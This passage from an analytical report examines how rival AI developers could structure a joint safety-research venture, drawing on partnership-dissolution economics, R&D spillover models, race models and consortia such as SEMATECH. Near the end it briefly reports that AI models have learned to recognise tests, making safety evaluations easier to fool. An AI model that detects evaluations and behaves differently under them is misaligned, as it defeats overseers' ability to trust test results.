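Since the shares add up to 100%, each partner must own between about 21% and 79%. The table applies the condition to the cluster. Its second column shows the money left over after each partner has received just enough to be willing to take part and report its valuation honestly.

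| Shares | Money left over ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 8.3 |
| 60% / 40% | 7.3 |
| 79% / 21% | about 0 |
| 90% / 10% | −7.7 |
| 100% / 0% | −16.7 |

The last row is the subsidy from Myerson and Satterthwaite's example.

Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that achieves the efficient division whenever it is possible. With two equal partners, the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. A partner that valued the cluster at $80 million would bid $32 million, and one that valued it at $40 million would bid $8 million. The first would take the cluster and pay $24 million to the second, which valued its half at $20 million. If the partners held 60% and 40%, the smaller shareholder would first pay the larger one $5 million.

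A simpler sealed-bid auction, in which only the winner pays, works in this example as long as neither partner owns more than 57.7%. Many real two-member partnerships instead have a buy-out clause that lets one partner name a price and the other decide whether to buy or sell at that price. This can give the asset to the partner that values it less. In the cluster example, a partner with half the shares and a valuation of $90 million would do best to name a price of $70 million. If the other partner valued the cluster at $80 million, it would buy.

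### When one partner knows more

These results assume that a partner's information affects only its own valuation. That may be reasonable for a computing cluster, whose value to each company depends on that company's own plans, but it is a poor assumption for safety techniques. If Anthropic knew that one of its training methods worked only on easy tests, the method would be worth less to Google DeepMind as well.

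*Partnerships, lemons and efficient trade* (Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, 2003) extended the theory to cases where one partner's information affects the asset's value to the other. Fieseler and colleagues found that, compared with independent valuations, an efficient division is harder to achieve when good news for one partner also raises the asset's value to the other, and easier when it lowers that value. News that a safety technique works would normally raise its value to both developers, so they would usually find an efficient division harder to achieve.

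Akerlof's used-car example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the informed partner owns half of an asset whose quality lies between 0 and 2, and the uninformed partner again values the asset at one and a half times its quality. The uninformed partner always values the asset more, so it should end up owning all of it. To be sure of buying the other half, it has to offer 1, the most that half could be worth to the informed partner. But that half is worth only 0.75 to the buyer on average. If the informed partner owns a quarter instead, the shortfall drops from 0.25 to 0.125. It disappears only if the uninformed partner owned everything from the start.

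In *Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values*, Jehiel and Pauzner (2004) proved that when only one partner is informed about the asset's value, there are many situations in which no procedure divides the asset efficiently and sole ownership does better than shared ownership. They give the example of an inventor and a venture-capital fund that jointly own a start-up. The inventor wants to sell her shares if she knows the project is failing and to buy the fund's shares if she knows it is succeeding, even when the fund could make better use of the company.

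They conclude that the partners may do better to give one partner full ownership before either knows the research results, and to trade again later if necessary. Even a lottery weighted by the partners' shares can do as well as keeping mixed ownership. In the earlier theory, by contrast, a lottery for sole ownership makes the eventual division less efficient.

Developers in a safety venture would fall between these cases, because each would know more about its own contributions. Jehiel and Pauzner note that when both partners are similarly informed, equal shares still minimise the subsidy needed, even if they can't eliminate it. In *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, a review of this literature, Moldovanu concludes that differences in what the partners know become a major obstacle once their valuations depend on each other's information. A 50–50 split is therefore much less helpful if one parent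 runs all the experiments and the other only reads the reports.

Both developers can keep using a technique after the venture ends, so they don't have to divide knowledge as they would a factory. Exclusive ownership would also make one company's models less safe. It is harder to divide what they can't both keep, such as computers, staff, and any exclusive right to sell a product. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the classic models to two parties negotiating over two assets, which is closer to this situation than a dispute over a single object.

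A partner can leave a research venture more easily than a shared factory because it keeps what its staff have learned, whereas leaving the factory would mean losing access to the machines. The partners therefore have less to fight over when they separate, but also less reason to stay together.

### Two vetoes

Equal ownership has a drawback while the venture is still running. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in 1990 that joint ownership is usually a bad arrangement, because each owner can stop the other from using the asset. This allows hold-up, in which one party invests and the other then uses a veto, or the first party's dependence, to demand better terms.

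Suppose one developer could spend 30 to improve a jointly owned test system, adding 50 to its value. If both owners must approve any use, the partner can refuse until it receives half of the improvement. The developer would get 25 for spending 30, so it doesn't invest. If the developer owned the system alone and could obtain 40 of the 50 without its partner's help, the two would bargain over only the remaining 10. The developer would get half of that, for a total of 45, so it would invest. The partner's incentives would be no worse, because it couldn't use the system without permission under joint ownership either. On this argument, sole ownership is better than joint ownership. *Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (Gattai and Natale, 2014) reviews the literature that applies this kind of theory to joint ventures.

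Stephanie Rosenkranz and Patrick Schmitz replied in 2003 that joint ownership can be best when the partners contribute know-how as well as effort. Sharing know-how helps the project, but it also makes the recipient less dependent on the partner who shared it.

Suppose that developer A owns the venture and developer B has a useful technique. Without the technique, the two can create 60 together and A can create 20 alone. B can bargain for half of the difference, which is 20. If B discloses the technique, they can create 100 together, but A can now create 80 alone, so B's share falls to 10. B therefore keeps quiet, even though disclosure would add 40 to the total. If they owned the venture jointly and A could do nothing without B's consent, B would receive 30 before disclosing and 50 afterwards, so the veto that discourages investment in the first example would encourage disclosure here.

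This argument has some force for safety research, where know-how is often the most valuable contribution. But the veto protects B only if A can't use the technique elsewhere. A's researchers could return from the venture and apply what they learned to A's own models without B's permission. The argument works better when the technique depends on something the venture controls, such as a large private data set or a secure system for running tests.

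A veto over a safety technique also raises a problem that a veto over an ordinary product doesn't. If a developer discovers that its model is dangerous, its competitor shouldn't be able to block the remedy to get better terms. Giving both parents a permanent right to use the venture's results in their own models would solve this, but it would also remove much of the protection that encouraged them to disclose.

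### Setting up the venture

The partners can't base their initial shares on the value of their contributions, because neither knows what the other's contributions are worth. Equal shares are easy to agree on, but if the partners received them immediately, one with poor techniques would get as much as one with good techniques. They could earn their shares in stages instead. In a ten-stage venture, each partner could receive 5% whenever it delivered a part that passed an agreed test. Two partners that passed every test would end up with 50% each, and a partner whose first part failed would get nothing.

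If one parent contributed much more than the other, cash could make up part of the difference. This would keep both holdings within the range where the partners can divide the venture's physical assets efficiently. As with a licence, the independent evaluator that runs the tests should report to both sides at the same time.

The board should require unanimous approval for as few decisions as possible. It makes sense for both parents to approve new members, sales of technology to outsiders, and the publication of dangerous details. The venture's director can decide ordinary research questions, and an independent board member could settle disputes about whether a part has passed.

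The parents could also make control depend on results. Dessein (2005), in *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances*, modelled an entrepreneur who knows more than an investor and gives up control to show that their aims agree. The wider the gap in knowledge, the more formal control the investor receives, but the less the investor interferes. Control shifts to the investor when things go badly. A developer confident in its technique could similarly agree to let its partner or the independent member take over the project if two stages in a row failed, which a developer that knew its technique was poor would be reluctant to do.

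The venture needs some staff from each parent because written instructions leave out too much. If both parents send only junior researchers, the venture may learn little, and each parent may conclude that the other has nothing valuable to share. The founding agreement can specify which experts will take part and for how long. It can also require every experiment to include people from both companies, so that the parents' knowledge differs less when they later divide the assets. The venture should also hire some researchers of its own, whose careers depend on its success rather than on either parent's.

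The partners also have to agree on background rights, the rights to techniques each partner owned before the venture began. Ankura's *Joint Venture Valuation* points out that one partner often provides technology or services to the venture on privileged terms while keeping ownership. It adds that partners can rarely use an auction to value these contributions.

For safety techniques, a limited licence to the venture is usually the better choice. The parent keeps its background technique and licenses one part at a time, so if the partner disappoints, the parent has handed over only the parts delivered so far. The licence should specify whether the other parent may use each part in its own products, because many of the venture's improvements will be useless without the technique they build on. If the right to use that technique ended with the venture, its owner could demand a large payment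 from a partner that had already trained a model with it. A permanent licence for the parts already delivered prevents this hold-up.

The partners should settle the terms of exit before they start the research, while neither knows whom the terms will favour. Each could keep what it had already received, and a partner that quit before completing the current stage could forfeit its deposit. For computers and other assets that only one partner can keep, they could either choose the eventual owner at the start or agree to use Cramton and colleagues' bidding game. Choosing the owner at the start is safer if one partner is likely to know much more than the other about an asset's value by the end.

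An option to buy out the other parent may encourage a company to treat the venture as a trial period for an acquisition. *The Control and Performance of Joint Ventures* reports that assets in joint ventures earned higher returns than assets in fully controlled subsidiaries, except in ventures with contractual options. The options may not have caused the difference, since partners that already distrust each other or expect trouble have more reason to ask for them. For two AI developers, a purchase option would also bring back the problem of pricing a technique, unless they fixed the price at the start.

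Finally, the agreement should not set a date for the last exchange. The venture could run until one parent gives notice, then continue for at least one more stage. The final stage should include only material that neither parent would gain much by withholding, such as maintenance notes and updated test scores.

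## What partners contribute and what they hold back

The parent companies of a research venture can agree on shares, votes and stages and still disappoint each other. Each parent decides how much research to do, which staff to send and how much of its knowledge to reveal, and its partner only partly sees these choices. Economists have studied the first of these choices in most detail, using models in which one company's research also benefits its rival.

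### Research that benefits a rival

In the standard model, from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), two companies sell the same product. If they make *Q* units between them, the price is *a* − *bQ*, where *a* is the price at which nobody would buy and *b* is how much the price falls with each extra unit. Before any research, each unit costs *A* to make.

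A company that does *x* units of research lowers its own unit cost by *x* and its rival's by β*x*. The spillover rate β ranges from 0, when the rival gets nothing, to 1, when the rival benefits as much as the company itself. The research costs γ*x*²/2, so each unit of research costs more than the last, and γ sets how steeply the cost rises.

The companies first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. In the second step, company *i*, whose rival is *j*, produces

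*qᵢ* = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*xᵢ* + (2β − 1)*xⱼ*] / 3*b*.

The main result depends on the last term. The rival's research lowers company *i*'s costs through the spillover, but it also lets the rival produce more cheaply and take sales from company *i*. These two effects cancel when the spillover rate β is 1/2. One company's research hurts the other at lower rates and helps it at higher ones.

A company that chooses its research alone ignores its effect on the rival. Each company then does

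*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If the companies choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

The two formulas give the same amount when β is 1/2. The table uses *a* − *A* = 100 and *b*γ = 2. Its last two columns show how much each company's unit cost falls from its own research and the spillover from its rival's combined.

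| Spillover rate β | Research per company, chosen separately | Research per company, chosen jointly | Fall in unit cost, separately | Fall in unit cost, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 31.6 | 56.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 80.0 |

At a spillover rate of 0.2, much of the reward for research comes from taking the rival's sales. Partners that set their research levels jointly stop doing this to each other, and research falls by 40%. At a rate of 0.8, companies that decide separately do little research because each can rely on the other's, and deciding jointly raises research by 78%.

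The companies would do even more research if they also set their output together. With *b* = 1, γ = 2 and a spillover rate of 0.8, each would do 37.8 units of research. But they would sell only 84 units between them, compared with 104 if they cooperated on research alone and 88 if they didn't cooperate at all. Customers would be worse off than with no cooperation, despite the extra research.

A footnote in the 1988 paper gives the wrong ranking of research levels for low spillovers. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum of the same title. In the corrected ranking, companies that don't cooperate at all do the most research when the spillover rate β is 0.4 or less, though still less than would be best for society. According to the erratum, β is higher for general research than for work on a specific application, and members of a cooperative agreement learn more from each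 other than outsiders do.

A joint budget for safety research would probably increase work on general methods, which rivals pick up quickly. It could reduce work on detailed training recipes, which rivals seldom see, unless the venture also requires partners to share them. Nobody seems to have measured how much of either kind of work spills over to rivals.

### Sharing results without sharing the effort

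A venture could oblige its parents to share all their findings but leave each to set its own research budget. In the model, this arrangement can lead to less technical progress than independent research. The erratum treats β = 1 as perfect communication, for example through integrated laboratories. In the last row of the table, companies that share everything but choose their research separately do only 14.3 units of research each. Because each can use the other's findings as well as its own, its costs fall by 28.6, but they would fall by 31.6 at a spillover rate of 0.2.

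Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) found the same effect in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, which compares several kinds of cooperation. When members of a venture share results but compete in their research spending, technology improves more slowly and prices are higher than when companies do their research independently. A venture that also coordinates spending produces the largest combined benefit for customers and companies when the companies compete by choosing quantities, and in most cases when they compete on price.

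A safety venture should require each parent company to contribute a minimum level of staff and computing power, and to share its results. The parents will find it easier to check how many processors each has supplied than whether each has contributed its best ideas.

These models also assume that everyone knows what a unit of research will achieve. They predict how much research companies would do without a valuation problem, so they can't show that joint ownership solves it. The result that cooperation can reduce research depends on the companies competing for the same customers. If they sold in separate markets, one company's research could only help the others, and setting research levels together would increase research at any spillover rate above zero.

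### Paying partners to reveal what they know

A joint venture can pool only the knowledge its partners disclose. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1991), in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, looked for payments that would make a company reveal knowledge to partners it will later compete against.

In one model, each company privately learns how much it knows and decides how much to reveal. The companies then work separately on an innovation worth *V*, which each either achieves or doesn't. Finally, they compete on price, so if two of them sell the innovation, neither makes a profit.

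The company that reveals the most becomes the leader and never pays a fee. If exactly one of the other companies succeeds, it pays the leader a fraction of *V* equal to the probability of success each company would have if all chose the effort that is best for society. If several of the others succeed, one chosen at random sells the innovation and pays the leader all of *V*. In both cases the leader stays out of the market, even if it has also succeeded, because a price war would destroy the profit used to pay it.

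Suppose two companies are pursuing an innovation worth 100, and a company with the leader's knowledge must spend 75*P*² to succeed with probability *P*. If the leader reveals everything, each company spends 12 and has a 40% chance of success. The leader expects a profit of 28, including the fee, and its partner expects 12. If the leader instead reveals so little that its partner has only a 5% chance, the leader raises its own chance to 63% and expects a profit of about 30. It therefore hides what it knows, although full disclosure would raise their combined gain from about 33 to 40.

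An entry fee solves this. If the partner has to pay the leader 12 for the right to do the research, the leader receives the whole gain of 40 and reveals everything. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that combining a licence fee with an entry fee always produces the best outcome in their model, as long as the leader can decide how many companies take part. Without an entry fee, *N* companies will still disclose fully if each would have at least a 1/*N* chance of success even with the lowest level of knowledge.

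The scheme is poorly suited to safety research. It assumes that partners can verify disclosed knowledge without effort or expense, so a company can hide what it knows but can't exaggerate it. A developer selling a poor method of training against deception can easily exaggerate its value, since the developer may not know that the method is poor.

The model also ranks companies on a single scale, where the leader knows everything the others know and more. AI developers' techniques are more likely to complement each other. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that companies with complementary knowledge might be less reluctant to share it, but that it may be hard to tell which of them revealed the most and should be paid.

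Finally, some companies that achieve the innovation aren't allowed to use it. This does little harm when the innovation is a cheaper way to make something that another company will sell anyway, but a company that can't use a safety technique still has a dangerous model on the market. Letting partners earn shares as they deliver would reward disclosure without this restriction.

### Second-rate staff

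Partners can also hold back their best researchers. The founders of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American research venture formed in 1982, were at first reluctant to send theirs, according to Bhattacharya and colleagues. The founders may have feared that these researchers would reveal more than they learned.

Free riding also leads partners to hold back, even when nothing leaks. Suppose that sending an excellent researcher to a two-parent venture instead of an average one gives each parent 12 units of value, but the sender loses 15 because its own work is delayed. Together, the parents would gain 24 and lose 15. The sender would gain only 12 and lose 15, so it sends the average researcher, and its partner does the same.

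A parent that wants to learn from its partner has a reason to send strong researchers, because weak ones may not understand what they see. But it will prefer researchers who learn quickly and say little. When both parents do this, management scholars call it a learning race. A parent that has learned what it wanted has little reason to keep contributing, so each tries to finish learning first, and the joint research suffers.

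### How rivals limit what they share

Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, list five kinds of knowledge that can leak during joint research. A company may learn the direction of its partner's research and whether an idea is feasible, how its own performance compares, and whom to try to hire. It may also obtain written material, such as formulas and designs, or pick up the unwritten skills and routines of its partner's staff.

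Oxley and Sampson consider the first three unavoidable in almost any research alliance. In a safety venture, for example, each parent's researchers would hear which approaches the other had abandoned, and a contract can't make them forget. Partners have more control over written material and unwritten skills. They can often divide a project into modules, work on these separately, and combine the results at the end.

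Oxley and Sampson expected direct competitors to keep their alliances narrow, because even a joint venture wouldn't protect them well enough. They tested this on 208 research alliances that began in 1996, each involving at least one company in electronics or telecommunications equipment. In 63% of the alliances, the partners only did research together, which Oxley and Sampson counted as narrow. In the rest, which they counted as broad, the partners also manufactured or marketed products together. One in five alliances was a joint venture, and the others were contracts.

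Partners from the same country were clearly less likely to form a broad alliance. Oxley and Sampson treat a shared home country as a sign of closer competition, which they admit is imperfect. Partners whose main business was in the same industry also tended to form narrower alliances, but this result was weak, significant only at the 10% level. None of the 37 alliances that combined research only with marketing paired companies in the same industry, compared with 15% of the research-only alliances.

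Companies that were not industry leaders formed broader alliances, perhaps because they had less to lose and hoped to overtake the leaders by working together. Partners whose patents covered similar technologies also formed broader alliances, probably because they could understand each other's work. But few partners in the sample had much technology in common, so the study can't show whether companies become more guarded when they work on nearly the same things.

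The largest AI developers are leaders in one industry, and several are based in the same country. Given this evidence, they would probably agree to a narrow venture that built shared tests but left each developer to train its own models. The venture would then exclude methods for training models not to deceive, although the value of these methods is the hardest to check by other means. The comparison isn't exact, because Oxley and Sampson measured whether research partners also made and sold products together, which a safety venture would not do.

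*Choosing Between Safeguards* argues that direct competitors are more likely to choose shared equity, because it lets them closely monitor what they share. It also argues that companies narrow an alliance's scope mainly when it has several partners or crosses national borders. Its data, from a variety of industries, support the claim about several partners, but Oxley and Sampson found no such effect in electronics and telecommunications. If that claim is right, two developers could share more in a joint venture than five could in a consortium.

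A joint venture also gives its parent companies only limited reassurance, because knowledge can still leak. Oxley and Sampson found that broad alliances are more likely to be joint ventures, but companies may choose a joint venture because they already trust each other enough to share widely.

### When one accident hurts everyone

These models and studies concern ordinary products, where a company usually gains if its rival's product is worse. Safety is different because an accident at one developer can bring regulation to all of them, so a developer that shares a good safety technique with a rival benefits even if the rival pays nothing.

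In the worked example, the owner of a good technique loses 70 by disclosing it, and a rival that can't judge it offers at most 60. Suppose that the 70 leaves out the benefit of a safer rival, and that a serious accident at the rival would cost the owner 1,000. If sharing the technique lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the owner gains 10 from the reduced risk and can accept the rival's offer of 60. If it lowers the chance by seven points, the owner would give the technique away.

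If an accident at one developer would also harm its rivals, owners of good safety techniques have an extra reason to share them, while owners of poor techniques gain little from sharing because their techniques prevent few accidents. Shared harm therefore works against adverse selection, but only if owners expect the harm to spread. A small accident might instead send a rival's customers to the owner, who would then gain from keeping its technique secret.

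Shared harm also changes the spillover model. With the numbers in the table, *b* = 1 and a spillover rate of 0.2, one more unit of research by one company lowers its rival's profit by about 18, which is why joint decisions reduce research. If that unit also lowered the rival's expected losses from accidents by more than 18, joint decisions would increase research instead. So the threshold of 1/2 applies to research that makes products cheaper, and should be lower for research that prevents shared accidents.

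Developers can free-ride, since each benefits from a safer industry whether or not it helps pay for the research. Because they share the harm from unsafe AI, developers are more willing to give away a technique they already have, but no single developer has enough reason to develop a new one. A joint budget helps with this problem.

### Cheaper safety and faster development

A developer may use a new safety technique to take more risk. Suppose it can release a model now or spend several more months testing it. Releasing now would earn an extra 20 but carries an 8% chance of an accident that would cost the developer 400. More testing would reduce that chance to 1%. Releasing now would therefore add 28 to the expected cost of accidents, more than the extra 20 it would earn, so the developer waits.

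Now a partner gives the developer a technique that halves both accident risks, to 4% for an early release and 0.5% for a later one. Releasing early adds only 14 to the expected cost, so the developer does it, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 4%. The developer is better off, but anyone else an accident would harm is worse off.

With a weaker technique that cut both risks by a quarter, the developer would still have waited, and its model would have been safer. A much stronger technique that cut both risks tenfold would have led to an early release with a risk of only 0.8%. If an early release had been worth 30 from the start, the developer would already have been taking the 8% risk, and halving it would have been a clear improvement. Sharing safety techniques is therefore most likely to backfire when developers are still being careful and the technique is good enough to persuade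 them to release early, but not good enough to make up for the extra risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, derives risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when safety improves, in a model of two states racing to deploy a technology. Each state can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. Making the technology more capable improves a state's odds in the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well. An advance in safety is more likely to reduce the total risk when the states are more hostile to each other, because hostile states are already deploying dangerous versions.

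The result depends on the state being able to trade safety for performance. A technique that makes every version safer without making the riskier ones more attractive would not have this effect, though such techniques may be rare. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive version of a related model from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents a hypothetical breakthrough that every company and government learns about and that makes many, but not all, AI systems safe with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and that people also have to think about how they deploy and govern it.

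When a safety technique that also improves performance leaks to a company that is behind, it helps that company catch up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing company is very weak, that company doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it increases the danger. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing company is close enough to have a chance, it cuts corners to win, and the danger falls once it has caught up.

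Commercial rivals are probably less hostile than rival states, which suggests the first case. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's previous move. A simplified game with a few anonymous players is weak evidence about companies that have boards, lawyers and reputations.

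*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race by choosing each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything it has earned, including any prize. Only that company bears the risk, so the game leaves out the shared harm that would give real developers a reason to help each other.

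### Tying safety techniques to restraint

Research on races between AI developers grew out of work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises that work as showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lists other influences that researchers have found since, including what competitors know about each other's capabilities and how far ahead the leader is. A safety venture would affect both, even if its parent companies intended only to share research. Developers that learn they are far apart may feel less pressure to rush, but two that learn they are almost level may cut back on testing to win.

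*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* identifies three sources of the pressure to race: impatience for future profits, disregard for the harm an accident does to others, and the contest itself. Sharing safety techniques can make accidents less likely, but it does not reduce the prize for coming first.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would do this without government intervention. At every moment each company chooses a speed, from a complete pause to full racing. If neither company is ahead, both pause as long as their models are not too far above the safe level, and both race once their models are well beyond it.

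*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a game-theoretic model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which companies can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. The companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. These results suggest that a safety venture may remove some of the fear that makes developers slow down, but may also let them see enough of each other's work to trust a pause.

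Partners could prevent risk compensation by deciding together when to release a model. In the example above, suppose an accident would cost each partner 400, or 800 in total. After the technique has halved both risks, releasing early would still add 28 to their combined expected losses and earn only 20, so they would wait.

Partners could make access to their techniques conditional on restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact between rival states in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority enforces the pact, so it lasts only if both states prefer keeping it to breaking it. When being first is very valuable, this happens only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large.

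Two developers that share techniques in stages could adopt a similar condition, under which a partner that released a model before completing the agreed tests would receive no further techniques. Each could see the other's public releases without special access. It would be much harder to catch a partner that used a shared technique to train a more dangerous model and ran it only inside the company.

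## Research consortia between rivals in other industries

Competitors in several other industries have pooled research, and some left records of what members contributed, what they withheld and which results could be measured. Most of these collaborations used a membership body or a contract, so they provide better evidence about consortia than about jointly owned companies.

### SEMATECH

In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing. They had been losing ground to Japanese competitors, and the US Department of Defense matched their contributions with up to $100 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore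 paid 2%, and one with sales of $6 billion paid 0.25%. Members also supplied about 220 of the 400 technical staff at the laboratory in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months each. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members could still do any research of their own.

SEMATECH's members held back their chip designs and much of their manufacturing know-how because they competed on both. This is the usual explanation for why the consortium changed direction early on. It had begun by testing equipment and developing processes on its own production line, but it increasingly paid equipment makers to build better machines. It spent less than $30 million on these projects in 1989 and about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. The equipment makers didn't compete with the members, and a member could judge a finished machine by running it.

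LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. They complained that it had given up developing processes for advanced chips to give cash to equipment companies. It also became harder for members to keep the benefits to themselves. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members any machine developed with SEMATECH's help. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991, though its members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

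Irwin and Klenow studied how membership in Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, affected research spending. Membership could raise spending by committing companies to research that each would otherwise have left to others, or lower it by reducing duplicated work. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American chip companies, six of them founding members, between 1970 and 1993. After adjusting for each company's usual level, its age and the year, they found that membership lowered the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. A drop of 1.4 points would mean that the members together spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have.

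Their formula shows how a consortium can save this much even if most of its research is of little use to any one member. Suppose each dollar of SEMATECH's research replaces θ dollars of a member's own. If fourteen equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government doubles the money, the consortium's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales while paying dues of 1%. A net fall of 1.4 percentage points implies that θ was about 0.09, meaning each dollar of SEMATECH's research replaced about nine cents of a member's own.

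A smaller consortium has fewer members to share the cost, so its research has to be more useful to each of them. The table shows the value of θ at which a member just recovers its dues.

| Equal members | With matching government money | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Two AI developers could choose joint research that suited them both, so a dollar spent on it would probably replace more than nine cents of each company's own research spending. But without a subsidy, it would have to replace at least fifty cents before the venture saved them any money. A two-company venture is therefore easier to justify for research that neither company could do alone than as a way to save money on work they both do already.

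The estimate has weaknesses because the sample leaves out IBM, AT&T and other members whose main business was not chips, and because companies chose whether to join. Still, the National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* seems too harsh in describing the effect as small and marginally significant. The estimate is more than two and a half times its standard error in seven of Irwin and Klenow's eight versions, and the 1.4-point effect was more than a tenth of the members' research. Members' profits rose relative to those of other companies, but the results on productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

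Outside testers such as Apollo Research and Meridian Labs play roughly the same role for AI developers as equipment makers do for chipmakers. Developers could jointly pay them to build better test environments without showing each other how they train their models. But a fall in research spending would be less welcome in AI safety than in chipmaking, because a second team looking for the same dangerous fault may find something the first team missed.

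### Government-sponsored consortia in Japan

Japan's government organised so many consortia that economists could compare the successful ones with the rest. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) uses data on about 145 of the research projects between companies that the government helped set up from 1980 to 1992. The government usually paid part of the cost, encouraged members to share all their results, and tried to bring together companies with complementary assets. Many of the members were not direct rivals. Before 1990, the consortium itself usually owned the patents that came directly from its research.

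Branstetter and Sakakibara measured success by how many patents members applied for in their consortium's target fields. They compared the numbers before, during and after the project with those of similar companies that had not joined. They also counted American patents, which Japanese companies tended to seek only for their most promising inventions. Patenting rose in both groups once a consortium started, but more among members. In the strictest comparison, which used American patents, the members' advantage was only about 5%.

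The timing suggests members held back some discoveries. Their lead over other companies shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when half the consortia ended, and then grew sharply from the ninth year. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect members waited to patent useful discoveries until they could do so in their own names. Members may also have needed those years to build on what they had learned. In interviews, companies said that when a technology looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel in-house project so they would be ready to sell it. A safety venture that kept all the rights to its discoveries would give its parent companies the same reason to delay. This supports giving each parent a permanent right to use the results.

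Branstetter and Sakakibara also tested the predictions that spillovers help a consortium and that rivalry between its members hurts it. They measured potential spillovers by how similar the members' patents were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rivalry by how often members met in 591 narrowly defined product markets. In a version using American patents, a one-standard-deviation increase in technological similarity went with about 14% more patents after the consortium began, relative to before, while a one-standard-deviation increase in product-market overlap went with about 8% fewer.

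The evidence for spillovers is much stronger than the evidence for rivalry. Technological similarity helped in every version Branstetter and Sakakibara reported, but the effect of rivalry was often statistically insignificant. Consortia doing basic research had better results, while a centralised organisation made no clear difference. A larger budget also seemed to matter little, though this may reflect poor data, since they had to assume that members split each budget equally.

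The result on similarity can be consistent with the idea that partners should bring different assets. Two companies in the same field can have different techniques, and each is well placed to understand the other's. The measure may also miss fields that look unrelated but complement each other.

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that companies that frequently joined these consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. SEMATECH's members spent less on research, so consortia don't consistently raise or lower their members' spending.

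Leading AI developers work on similar technology, as the members of the more successful Japanese consortia did, so they should be able to learn a lot from each other. But they also sell to the same customers, which many of those members did not.

### Crash warnings at Ford and General Motors

Ford and General Motors founded the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership in 1995 to do research that carmakers needed before they could sell collision-avoidance systems. Other carmakers joined particular projects, and the US Department of Transportation paid part of the cost. The companies contributed engineers, test cars and money, but each kept its sensors, software and product plans to itself.

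One early project studied when a car should warn its driver of a collision ahead. A late warning is useless, and drivers learn to ignore one that comes too early. The researchers had ordinary drivers approach a mock car on a test track and brake at the last moment they thought possible. They used the results to work out when the warning should sound and to design tests that any carmaker could run on its own system. Ford and General Motors could therefore agree on what a good system should do without showing each other how theirs worked.

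Later projects developed a common format for the radio messages that cars use to transmit their position and speed to each other. These messages are useless unless other makes of car can read them, so each company gained more from a shared format than from a private one, and the valuation problem hardly arose. Even so, the US government proposed in early 2017 to require the technology in new cars and later withdrew the proposal.

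The partners measured whether drivers reacted in time and whether equipment from different companies worked together. Nobody seems to have measured how much sooner crash-avoidance systems reached customers because of the partnership. It has lasted for decades, which suggests its members find it worthwhile, but public money has covered some of the cost.

AI developers similarly need to agree on what counts as a safe result before they can compare their techniques. Their tests are easier to fool, though, because AI models have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test.

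### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

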